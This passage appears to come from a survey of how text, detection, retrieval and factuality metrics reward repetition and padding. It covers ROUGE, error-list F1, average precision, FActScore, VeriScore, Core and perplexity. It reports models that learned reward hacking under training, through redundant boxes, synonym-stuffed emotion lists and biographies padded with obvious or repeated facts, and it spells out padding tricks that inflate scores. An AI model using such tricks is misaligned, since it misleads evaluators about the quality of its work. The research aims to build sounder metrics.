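Another of their experiments does separate length from content. They cut their system's answers down to the first part, then repeated that part until it was as long as the original answer. The first tenth of each answer scored 17.4 on its own and 18.2 when repeated ten times, while the full answers scored 24.4. The first half scored 23.4 on its own and 23.6 when repeated twice. Repeating the first tenth recovered about a tenth of the lost score, and repeating the first half recovered about a fifth. They concluded that "simple repetition is insufficient" to explain why longer answers score higher. Still, repetition never lowered the score, even when nine-tenths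 of the text was redundant.

More seriously, the new system scored higher than people on ROUGE-L. It scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. In 203 comparisons, volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties. The volunteers were mostly computer science graduate students and were often unfamiliar with the topics. They said both answers were often fluent but one eventually drifted off topic.

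The human score may be somewhat too low, because people answering on Reddit can read the earlier replies and may deliberately say something different, which reduces the overlap between human answers. This is also a reason not to treat overlap as a sign of quality when a question has many good answers.

Some of the system's answers were repetitive. One answer, about protecting electronics with a metal enclosure, used the phrase "shield your electronics from solar flares" at least three times and scored 24.8, while a human answer to the same question scored 18.6. This is a single example, and the repetition may not explain the gap.

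Krishna and colleagues concluded that ROUGE-L was not a meaningful way to evaluate long answers because it couldn't reliably tell valid answers from invalid ones. They suggested scoring each sentence and combining the results, with penalties for short answers and for lack of diversity. Without the diversity penalty, an average over sentences would reward repeating the best one. They also suggested learned measures of meaning and checks of factual correctness, and considered human evaluation necessary despite its difficulties.

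### What long-answer evaluation uses now

By 2025–2026, evaluations of long answers had largely moved to AI judges and to rubrics, which are lists of qualities or specific points to check. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with agricultural experts, notes that ROUGE and BERTScore often disagree with human assessments of long answers. It uses several AI judges and runs each more than once to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias.

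There is still no standard score. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, combines several. It uses established methods that need no language model where it can. It uses G-Eval, which prompts a language model for a score, for other qualities, and VeriScore, which checks the separate claims in a text, for factuality.

Rubrics that score each criterion yes or no don't directly reward repetition. *RubricRAG* (2026) uses a judge that scores this way, modelled on the medical benchmark HealthBench. If a criterion is "mentions that white paint reflects heat", an answer gets the mark for saying so once and nothing more for saying it again. As with containment, the extra text doesn't lower the score unless another criterion penalises it, and a second phrasing may help if the judge missed the first.

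The rubric can also contain repetition. If two criteria describe the same point in different words, an answer that makes the point once gets credit twice, so that point counts for more than the others. This is a particular risk when a language model writes the rubric. *RubricRAG*, which generates rubrics automatically, therefore measures redundancy as the share of criterion pairs that are too similar.

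It is less clear how far to trust the judges themselves. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a broad range of judges on long outputs and found that their reliability varied with the type of task. Giving the judge a rubric or a reference answer helped, but not always enough to make it reliable.

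## What happens when a system is scored on a list of detected errors or labels?

In some tasks, a model produces a list instead of a text. In error detection, the model reads a source and a summary of it, then lists every statement in the summary that the source doesn't support. People have already marked the errors in the same summary, and a scorer matches the model's items to theirs to calculate precision, recall and F1.

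*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, "both 39 years old", land on the Moon on July 16, 1969. According to the source, Armstrong was 38 and July 16 was the launch date. A good list of the errors has two items. A model could also report the mistake about Armstrong's age three times in different wordings, and every item would be correct.

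### Repeating a confident finding

Suppose a summary contains 8 errors and a model lists 10 items, 4 of which are correct and describe different errors. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. The model then adds ten copies of one correct item. The table shows three ways to score the longer list.

| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit every correct item, copies included | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
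| Match one-to-one and count surplus copies as wrong | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Remove duplicates before scoring | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Under the rule in the top row, precision is the fraction of items that name a real error, so copies of a correct item raise it. Recall stays the same, which limits the gain in F1. With enough copies, precision approaches 1 and F1 approaches 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. That limit is 0.67 in this example.

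Ten copies of a wrong item would instead lower precision to 0.20, and ten copies of an item chosen at random would leave it at 0.40 on average. But if the model's most confident item is right 80% of the time, ten copies of it raise precision to 0.60 on average. Repetition raises precision on average as long as the model's most confident item is more likely to be right than one chosen at random.

### Should a duplicate count as a mistake?

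One-to-one matching gives credit for each marked error only once, so every further item about that error counts as a false alarm. This is a harsh penalty for unintentional repetition. If a model finds four errors, reports nothing false, but describes each error twice, its precision is 0.50. A model that reports the same four errors along with four false ones gets the same score. The false reports are worse because they could lead an editor to change a true statement, whereas duplicates only waste a little time.

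Duplicates can easily arise without any attempt to raise the score. Some systems split a summary into short statements and check each one separately. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example "The government presented new measures to stabilize prices", where the central bank had actually introduced the measures. Two of the resulting statements name the government, so the system reports one error twice.

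Removing duplicates before scoring avoids penalizing such a system, but someone has to decide which items are duplicates. Two error descriptions in the same study read "The first name of Platt is not in the text" and "The first name of Thomson is not in the text". They differ by one word but describe separate errors, so merging them would lower recall. Two descriptions of the same error, on the other hand, may share hardly any words.

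A scorer can use the matches to find repeats instead of comparing the texts. If two items match the same marked error, it can leave the extra one out of the count. This gives 4/10 in the example, but repeated false alarms match nothing, so they would still count separately. It also lets a system repeat correct items without penalty.

Penalising duplicates is the better default for a benchmark. Developers can remove duplicates from their system's list before submitting it, and the score then doesn't depend on how well the scorer recognises paraphrases. Ignoring duplicates is fairer when the goal is only to learn which errors a model can find and nobody will read the raw list, but the number of duplicates is still worth reporting.

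### A benchmark that credits each error once

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL to test how well language models locate errors in summaries. They started with 1,650 examples from DeFacto, an older dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with each summary. They rewrote the explanations so that each described one error, then asked GPT-4o to suggest errors that DeFacto had missed and checked its suggestions by hand.

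This raised the number of marked errors from 1,627 to 2,131. It also revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled as consistent with their sources. When an error is left unmarked, a model that finds it is marked down for a false alarm. The finished dataset has 1,405 summaries, 284 of them without errors.

GPT-4o is also the judge. It receives the summary, the marked errors and the model's list, and pairs each item on the list with one marked error or none. Two descriptions match if they identify the same fact as wrong, even if they give different reasons. Vague descriptions don't match anything.

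The judge may match several items in a model's list to the same error. The researchers therefore calculate precision by dividing the number of marked errors with at least one match, rather than the number of matching items, by the length of the list. This gives the same result as one-to-one matching. They chose this method because models might repeat an item, by accident or to raise precision, and because they had found removing duplicates less reliable for free text.

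To validate the judge, people did the same matching on outputs from four models for 140 summaries. The judge's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 when measured against the human matches.

The judge thus missed about 8% of the matches that people made, so adding a rephrased copy of an item could occasionally earn credit that the original wording didn't. Under this rule, though, the copy wouldn't raise the score on average. As with ROUGE, an addition raises the expected score only if its chance of a new match is more than half the current F1, which is about 33% for the best system in the study.

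Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with an F1 of 0.67 when told to reason step by step. The average F1 across the four models was 0.60 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.55 with a pipeline that split the summary into separate statements and merged duplicate findings, and 0.46 with a plain prompt.

The models often reported details that the summary had left out, although they were instructed not to. They also missed unsupported statements that happened to be true. When people replaced such statements with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements. All four models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

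A different scoring rule could have changed the ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B found 54% of the errors and had an F1 of 0.56. If every copy of a correct item had earned credit, enough repetition could have raised its F1 close to 0.70, above the best score in the study.

### Duplicate boxes in object detection

Object detection has a similar problem. A model draws boxes around the objects in an image, and the scorer compares them with boxes that people drew. If two predicted boxes surround the same dog, only one can match it, and the other normally counts as a false positive. The scoring rule in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023), for instance, penalises multiple boxes around one object.

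Several recent systems use one-to-one matching to calculate rewards during training. With N true boxes and K predicted ones, *VideoSeg-R1* (2025) adds 1/max(N, K) for each matched pair that overlaps enough. In the ten-item example above, adding the copies would lower this reward from 0.40 to 0.20. *Artemis* (2025) also matches boxes one-to-one, and multiplies the reward by a penalty that encourages the model to predict the right number of boxes.

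However, counting a duplicate as a false positive doesn't always lower the final score. The standard score, average precision (AP), is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with predictions sorted from most to least confident. A false positive lowers the precision measured at each correct prediction ranked below it, so a duplicate ranked below all the correct predictions doesn't change AP.

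*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with ten predictions for ten objects, one of them wrong. AP is 0.81 when the wrong prediction is the most confident, but 0.90 when it is the least confident, which is the same score the model would get without it.

Low-confidence duplicates can therefore raise AP but not lower it. In another of their examples, a model makes four predictions for four objects and gets three right, for an AP of 0.75. Adding eight slightly shifted copies produces one new match and raises AP to 0.875. F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.50 because it penalizes every surplus prediction.

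Jena and colleagues studied models that trace the outline of each object, and found that several popular designs benefited from this weakness. Most such models delete overlapping predictions. In one comparison, replacing this step with one that mainly lowers the confidence of duplicates added 286 false positives and only 5 correct predictions, and AP didn't penalise the false positives. The researchers proposed measuring duplicates separately, but their measure can't replace AP because a model that predicts nothing gets a perfect score on it.

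The weakness also matters when AP is the training reward. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed reward hacking in object detection, where the model raised its reward without doing the task better. They multiplied the reward by min(1, true boxes / predicted boxes) to discourage redundant boxes, which improved detection.

### Near-duplicate passages in search results

In search, the duplicates are usually already in the collection. The deep learning track at TREC, a series of search evaluations run by NIST, used a collection of 138 million web passages. Systems ranked passages for each query, and human assessors judged how relevant the passages were. Duplicates accounted for 1,715 of the 10,828 passage judgments in 2021.

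For 2022 the organisers grouped near-duplicates, had assessors judge one passage from each group, and gave the others the same label. This reduced wasted judgments to about 2%. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, estimate that without this step they could have completed only 64 queries instead of 76.

They also scored the systems' rankings with and without near-duplicates, using precision at 10 and nDCG@10. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten results that are relevant. nDCG@10 gives more credit to relevant results near the top and divides the total by that of an ideal ranking. Keeping the copies raised precision at 10 somewhat for most systems, because some had several copies of a relevant passage in their top ten. It barely changed nDCG@10, and the order of the systems stayed mostly the same on both scores. One likely reason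 nDCG@10 changed less is that the ideal ranking can include copies too.

This is reassuring about ordinary search systems, but it doesn't show that either score would resist deliberate padding. For one query, assessors judged four passages highly relevant, and labelling the copies increased that number to 42,396. A system could fill its top ten with copies of one relevant passage and get a perfect precision at 10, though a reader would learn nothing from the other nine results.

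The official scores still credit copies. Excluding copies would have required everyone who reused the test collection to remove duplicates from their own results, adding work and a chance of error. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 track also gave all near-duplicates the same label.

### Free synonyms in emotion recognition

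Ignoring duplicates caused more trouble in a task where a model lists the emotions a person shows in a video. The model can use any words, so the scorer has to match words with similar meanings, such as "joyful" and "happy". It reduces each word to its base form, replaces synonyms with a single word, and groups related emotions using five emotion wheels, which are diagrams that arrange specific emotions under broader ones. After dropping duplicates, it calculates F1 for each wheel and averages the five results.

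In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score highest. The model learned to give long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) had already described the same behaviour.

If the correct label is "happy", the answer "happy, joyful, cheerful" scores the same as "happy" alone, because all three words count as one. Synonyms therefore earn no direct credit and incur no penalty, but each extra word is another chance to match a label. Two words grouped together on one emotion wheel may also be in different groups on another. Some of the extra words may have named different emotions, which would be hedging rather than repetition. Either way, the lists became slower to produce and harder to read.

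Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by one of three length penalties. If n is the number of words in the answer and t the number of correct labels, each penalty is 1 when n is at most t. For longer answers, the penalties are

P1 = 1/(n − t + 1), P2 = t/n, and P3 = log t / log n.

P2 is the same factor that Shen and colleagues used for boxes. With four correct labels, the reward is multiplied by the following amounts.

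| Words in the answer | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the emotion score only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 68.05 with P3, 67.79 with P2 and 67.60 with P1. An earlier model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84, so most of the improvement didn't depend on long lists. The researchers preferred P2 and P3 because P1, the strictest in general, made the reward deteriorate during training. Over three runs, P2 averaged 68.05 and P3 averaged 68.00, which is too close to choose between them.

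P3 is usually the most lenient of the three formulas, but if there is only one correct label, log t is zero, and any answer of two or more words gets no reward. All three also fail to penalize some padding. If a video has four correct labels and the model has found two, it can add two synonyms without penalty. One-to-one matching would count both as surplus.

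## Can a text look more factual by repeating safe facts?

To measure the accuracy of a biography or a long answer, the scorer has to extract a list of short statements, called claims, from the text, whereas an error detector supplies its own list of items to count. If the text repeats a claim, the list does too, and each copy of a true claim can count as another correct claim.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

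Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that a source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used way to measure it. They asked language models for biographies and scored each one in three steps:

1. A language model splits every sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. For each fact, the scorer retrieves passages from a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether the fact is true according to them.
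3. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts.

The model's overall score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding any it declined to write. Sentences are split into individual facts because one sentence often mixes truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

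When people checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. In all three of these early systems, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the beginning. A model could therefore raise its score by repeating its opening facts instead of moving on to riskier ones.

Nothing in the three steps prevents a text from looking more factual by repeating safe facts. Min and colleagues assume that every fact is equally important and that pieces of information in the source don't overlap, but they make no assumption about overlap in the text they are scoring. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a biography of Joe Biden that consists of "Biden is a human" ten times. The scorer extracts ten claims, finds all ten true, and reports 100%.

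The human checkers could also label a fact irrelevant, which counted against the text. That label wouldn't have caught the Biden example, because the sentence is about Biden. The automatic version checks only whether each fact is true or false.

### Length requirements that copies can meet

Factual precision alone favours saying very little, since a single safe sentence can score 100%. Min and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the average number of facts, but repeating a fact increases that number too.

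The program that Min (2023) released with FActScore also includes a length penalty. If a text has n facts and n is 10 or less, the program multiplies its precision by

e^(1 − 10/n).

The program lowers the score of texts with fewer than ten facts, but repeated facts can count towards the ten. It drops a fact if its exact wording has already come up in the same sentence, but it doesn't compare facts from different sentences. When a whole sentence occurs twice, the program splits it into facts only once but adds those facts to the list both times.

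| Copies of "Biden is a human" | Precision | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 100% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 37% |
| 8 | 100% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Repetition also raises the scores of less absurd texts. A one-sentence biography with four true facts scores 22%, while three copies of it score 100%. The penalty for short texts is optional, and according to Min's documentation it rarely changes the ranking of systems unless some of them always write very short texts. Those systems would also gain the most from repeating themselves.

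SAFE, a later method, measures length differently. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe how it works. It extracts claims with FActScore's instructions, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense on its own, removes claims that aren't relevant enough to check, and looks for evidence for the rest with Google Search. The results go into a score called F1@K. If a text has S supported claims and N unsupported ones,

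precision = S/(S + N), recall = min(S/K, 1),

and F1@K is their harmonic mean. K is the number of supported claims a text needs for full recall.

In error detection, copies couldn't raise recall because the scorer measured it against a list of marked errors. F1@K has no such list, since nobody can write down every fact that a good biography might contain. Its "recall" is only a count of claims, so a repeated claim can raise it just as a new one can.

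Suppose a text has ten claims, six of them supported, and K is 20. The table shows what happens when the writer adds ten copies of a supported claim.

| Text and counting rule | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| With copies, all counted | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With copies, counted for precision only | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| With copies, duplicates removed first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

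The score doubles if every copy counts, because the copies raise both precision and recall. Once a text has K supported claims, further copies can raise only its precision.

SAFE's relevance check doesn't catch repetition, because a repeated fact is as relevant as the original. SAFE can even extract overlapping claims from a text that doesn't repeat itself. Song and colleagues give an example in which it extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, so are the other three. The scorer can therefore count a single fact four times if it divides the sentence finely enough.

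Song and colleagues' own score, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims but keeps F1@K. They set K to the median number of claims in the responses to each type of question, which was 26 for biographies. Twenty-six copies of one true sentence would therefore earn full marks if the scorer counted them all. If enough systems padded their responses, they would also raise the median, which would lower the recall of systems that didn't pad.

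Length can make a large difference to F1@K. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 56.0 and 43.5. They attribute the lower score to that version's shorter responses, which averaged 8.6 sentences, compared with 16.0 for the other version. They also note that F1@K favours longer outputs and that longer answers aren't always better.

### Models that learned to write safe biographies

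Jiang and colleagues tested whether models could learn to exploit factual precision. They wrote two kinds of biography for five people. The first stated only the obvious, for example that the footballer Adil Rami "has life" and "can move". The second repeated one easy fact in many wordings, such as "Adil Rami plays football" and "Adil Rami's profession is football".

They showed these examples to Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, and had it write more of each kind. They then fine-tuned copies of Mistral and of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the new texts so that the models wrote this way when given an ordinary request for a biography. The full dataset covered 1,024 people, including a separate group for testing.

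The table gives Mistral's factual precision, in percent, with and without Core, the paper's method for removing obvious and repeated claims before scoring. It includes one other domain, answers to medical questions. The SAFE figures are precision rather than F1@K, so they exclude extra credit for length.

| Texts and scorer | Core | Normal | Obvious | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | Without | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
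| Biographies, FActScore | With | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | Without | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| Biographies, SAFE | With | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |
| Medical answers, SAFE | Without | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Medical answers, SAFE | With | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The useless biographies scored 24 to 29 points higher than the normal ones on FActScore without Core, but well below them with Core. The gains without Core were much smaller for medical answers, where the normal texts already scored 83.4%. This fits the averaging formula, because adding safe facts raises the average most in texts with many errors.

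The experiment doesn't cleanly separate repetition from obviousness. Some of the "obvious" examples restate the same point, such as that a person exists, and the instructions for the "repetitive" ones also called for obvious facts. The repetitive style also included hedging by listing alternatives when a fact was uncertain.

GPT-2 scored 82.2% on FActScore with obvious biographies but only 35.4% with repetitive ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must produce a true claim about a person before repetition can raise its score, since copies of a false claim lower precision. On geographical topics, however, GPT-2's repetitive texts scored higher than its obvious ones, at 80.7% compared with 75.8%. The paper gives no scores for normal GPT-2 texts, so it isn't clear how much either style helped.

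In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether safe sentences could make up for errors. They extracted the supported claims from ordinary biographies and had GPT-3.5 make about half of them false. GPT-4o merged the claims back into readable texts, and the researchers added sentences from the fine-tuned models at the end.

With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies overtook the clean ones on FActScore, even though all the false statements were still there. With Core, the corrupted biographies never overtook the clean ones.

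### How Core chooses which claims to score

Core runs after claims are extracted and before they are fact-checked. It checks how informative each claim is and whether it overlaps with the others, but not whether it is true.

**Each claim gets a weight.** The method starts with a list of statements that are likely to be true of anyone or anything in the domain. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues used nine, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A model then estimates how probable the claim c is given each statement h on this list. The weight is

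w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h).

Improbable claims get higher weights because they are more surprising. A claim with a probability of 1 would have a weight of zero. In practice, the researchers subtract a small amount from the weights, so claims that follow from the list fall slightly below zero and are excluded.

**An optimiser picks the heaviest set without overlaps.** A second model checks every pair of claims for entailment, the relation in which one statement's truth guarantees another's. Let x_i be 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Core then solves an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which the variables must be whole numbers:

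maximise Σ w_i x_i, subject to x_i + x_j ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i.

Under this constraint, Core can keep at most one claim from any such pair. Another constraint requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because the extraction step sometimes produces claims that the text didn't make. The scorer then calculates precision on only the chosen claims.

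Suppose a short biography of Marie Curie yields the five claims below. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Claim | True? | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Curie was a person. | Yes | 1 | Just below 0 |
| 2. Curie won a Nobel Prize. | Yes | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 3. Curie was a Nobel Prize winner. | Yes | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 4. Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Yes | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
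| 5. Curie was born in Vienna. | No | 0.005 | 5.3 |

Four of the five claims are true, so ordinary factual precision is 80%. Core drops claim 1 because it is true of everyone in the domain. Claims 2 and 3 entail each other, and claim 4 entails both, so Core can keep only one of the three. The best choice is claim 4, which leaves claims 4 and 5, with a total weight of 12.9. One of the two is true, so the score falls to 50%.

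The weights are necessary because removing overlaps doesn't by itself determine which claim to keep. With equal weights, claims 2, 3 and 4 would be equally good choices, and a scorer might keep the vaguest. Equal weights would also favour splitting a sentence into as many claims as possible. With its own weights, Core keeps a detailed claim over two smaller claims derived from it if the detailed claim's weight is greater than the sum of the other two.

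### What Core can get wrong

Core depends on the model that checks for entailment. If that model failed to detect that claim 4 entails claim 2, Core would keep both and the Curie biography would score 67%. The opposite mistake would merge claims with different meanings. Jiang and colleagues tried three entailment models and found correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between the resulting scores. However, they tested this on Mistral's normal texts, so it doesn't show how well the scores would correlate on heavily padded ones.

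The number of checks also grows quickly with the number of claims. Thirty claims make 870 ordered pairs. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the overhead as minimal in practice, because the extra steps can run in parallel with the rest.

Core can also lower the scores of honest texts. If the biography had dated Curie's physics prize to 1904, claims 2 and 3 would still be true, and ordinary precision would be 60%. Core would keep only the detailed claim with the wrong year and the claim with the false birthplace, so the score would be zero. In the experiment, normal biographies lost 4.4 points on FActScore, and normal medical answers lost 12.1 points on SAFE. Some of the drop may be justified, since ordinary texts also contain obvious and repeated claims. How much is unclear, because the researchers judged Core by how it changed the scores of good and bad texts, not by comparing it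 with human ratings.

A very low Core score also doesn't mean that a text is false. GPT-2's obvious biographies scored 0.68%, most likely because Core discarded nearly all their claims. Anyone checking a text for errors should therefore look at ordinary precision too.

Some forms of padding could still work. The weights determine which claims Core keeps, but every claim it keeps counts equally in the final score. A writer could therefore pad a text with many dull facts that don't entail one another and don't follow from the list of common truths. Core also has no minimum length, so one obscure but true claim could score 100%. A length penalty would solve that problem only if the scorer counted the claims after Core had removed the duplicates. Jiang and colleagues say that Core isn't guaranteed to stop every trick and depends on the quality of the models it uses.

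### Do newer methods remove duplicate claims?

Removing duplicates has not become a standard part of factuality scoring. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, still divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to be more accurate, defines F1@K by the number of supported facts in a response. Under that definition, K copies of one true sentence would get a perfect score, although the paper states that only a response that is both highly factual and sufficiently detailed can get a high F1@K.

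*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) prevents copies from raising recall. The model receives a list of claims and has to include all of them, and recall counts each one once, however often the text repeats it. Precision still counts every supported claim in the text, including copies, so this is the case in the third row of the F1@20 table, where ten copies raise the score from 0.40 to 0.44 instead of 0.80.

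*Beyond Precision* (2026) applies a similar idea to open questions, which come with no list of reference facts. It builds a list from documents retrieved for the question, then measures recall by how well the response covers that list. Repeating a claim verbatim adds no coverage. A separate precision score still measures how well evidence supports the claims in the response. The recall score is only as good as the retrieved documents, since a true fact missing from them earns no credit for coverage.

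*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a factuality reward for training that is designed to be "robust to redundancy". The method represents the response's sentences and claims as vectors to compare their meanings, and weights the claims by semantic density. This is a softer remedy than Core's, which selects a set of claims without overlaps, because it only changes how much each claim counts.

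The most direct recent evidence comes from Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, who reproduced five methods for training models to be more accurate. Three of them reward the claims in long responses. FLAME ranks responses by factual precision, FactAlign uses SAFE's F1@100, and FactGRPO's reward includes the term

S/(1 + T),

where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. None of these three formulas discounts repeated claims. The FactGRPO term even rises slightly if a response repeats itself in full. With six supported claims out of ten, it is 6/11, or 0.55, and with the whole text twice it is 12/21, or 0.57. The other two methods, KnowRL and FAITH, use rewards built for short questions with a known correct answer.

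Amatya and colleagues scored all five with VeriScore and found that it gave credit for both repeated and irrelevant claims. For the models that wrote long responses, filtering out the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. Between 36% and 46% of those models' biographies contained at least one true but off-topic claim, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of such claims. These figures show how much irrelevant claims can add to a score, but not how often the models repeated themselves.

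The filter probably removed too many claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand and found that the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The true effect of irrelevant claims is therefore likely to be smaller than measured. VeriScore's fact check was similarly uneven, with 97% of its acceptances correct but only 65% of its rejections. Better fact-checking would do little to stop padding, because a copied claim is usually true.

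Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims next to the score, as Min and colleagues did in 2023. To reveal padding, that number would have to include only distinct claims, so ten statements that Biden is a human would count as one.

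## Do language models used as scorers prefer text that repeats itself?

Researchers can also use a language model to score text by measuring how predictable the text is to the model, comparing the model's internal representations of two texts, or asking the model for a verdict. Scores based on predictability often improve when a text repeats itself. Verdicts from AI judges vary more. Two of three judges tested in 2023 nearly always chose a padded answer over the original, and later results depend on the model and the prompt.

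### Perplexity falls with each copy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)),

where m is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Some researchers have used low perplexity as a sign of fluency, because clumsy or ungrammatical text tends to be hard to predict.

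Repeated text is easy to predict because the model can use what came before. Many words could follow "the ferry sank". But if "the ferry sank off Bergen" has already appeared, "off" becomes more likely the second time, and after three copies a fourth is close to certain.

The logarithm of perplexity is an average over tokens, so a copy lowers perplexity, which counts as an improvement, whenever the copied tokens are easier to predict on average than the text so far. Suppose each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.05, which gives a perplexity of 20. If the probability of each token rises to 0.5 in a second copy, 0.8 in a third and 0.9 in a fourth, the perplexity of the whole text falls to 6.3, 3.7 and 2.7, although the sentence is no better written.

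Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested this with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. They repeated either the whole passage or only its end. Repeating the whole passage two, three or four times lowered its perplexity substantially.

| Text added at the end | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
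|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, 12 times | 35 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A few passages with very high perplexities distort the averages, so the last column is more informative. Adding one stray token made most passages less predictable, as it should if predictability measures quality. But repeating the last ten tokens just once made nearly every passage more predictable.

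Wang and colleagues also found that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, so length could explain part of the drop, but probably not much of it, because repeating the last ten tokens once lengthened the average passage only from 87 tokens to 96. The problem isn't limited to old models like GPT-2, since any model that makes good use of earlier text will predict a copy easily.

### Thirty copies of the last four tokens

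He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of scores in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They damaged human-written texts in various ways and checked whether each score fell. For the repetition test, they added 10, 20 or 30 copies of a text's last four tokens, so one passage ended "dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur."

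Two versions of perplexity failed the test. One used GPT-2. The other used RoBERTa, a model that predicts each token from the text on both sides of it. BARTScore failed too. It shows one text to a model called BART and calculates the average log probability of another text, in one of several directions:

- Precision uses the probability of the candidate, given the reference.
- Recall uses the probability of the reference, given the candidate.
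- Faithfulness uses the probability of the candidate, given the source document.

The F version of BARTScore is the mean of precision and recall. The table gives some of the results. Its BARTScore figures come from the model trained on news summaries. Higher is better for every metric except perplexity, where lower is better.

| Score | Texts | Undamaged | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
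| GPT-2 perplexity | Wikipedia passages | 21.8 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| RoBERTa perplexity | Wikipedia passages | 2.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| BARTScore precision | Summaries | −2.72 | −2.12 | −1.68 | −1.45 |
| BARTScore recall | Summaries | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| BARTScore faithfulness | Summaries | −1.38 | −1.49 | −1.22 | −1.09 |
| BARTScore F | Translations | −2.17 | −1.89 | −1.72 | −1.65 |
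| BLEURT | Translations | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

BARTScore precision averages over the candidate's tokens, so every copy counts towards the average. The rise from −2.72 to −1.45 means the typical probability of a token went from about 7% to 23%. Recall barely moved; it averages over the reference's tokens, which don't include the copies.

The faithfulness score fell with ten copies, but by twenty it was higher than the score for the undamaged summaries. This fits the way repeated text gradually becomes more predictable. In one passage that He and colleagues examined token by token, the first copy of the phrase "hard to miss" was only slightly more probable than the original, and later copies were increasingly probable.

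BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings, passed the test because it scored every damaged translation below the clean one, but it scored 30 copies slightly higher than 10 copies.

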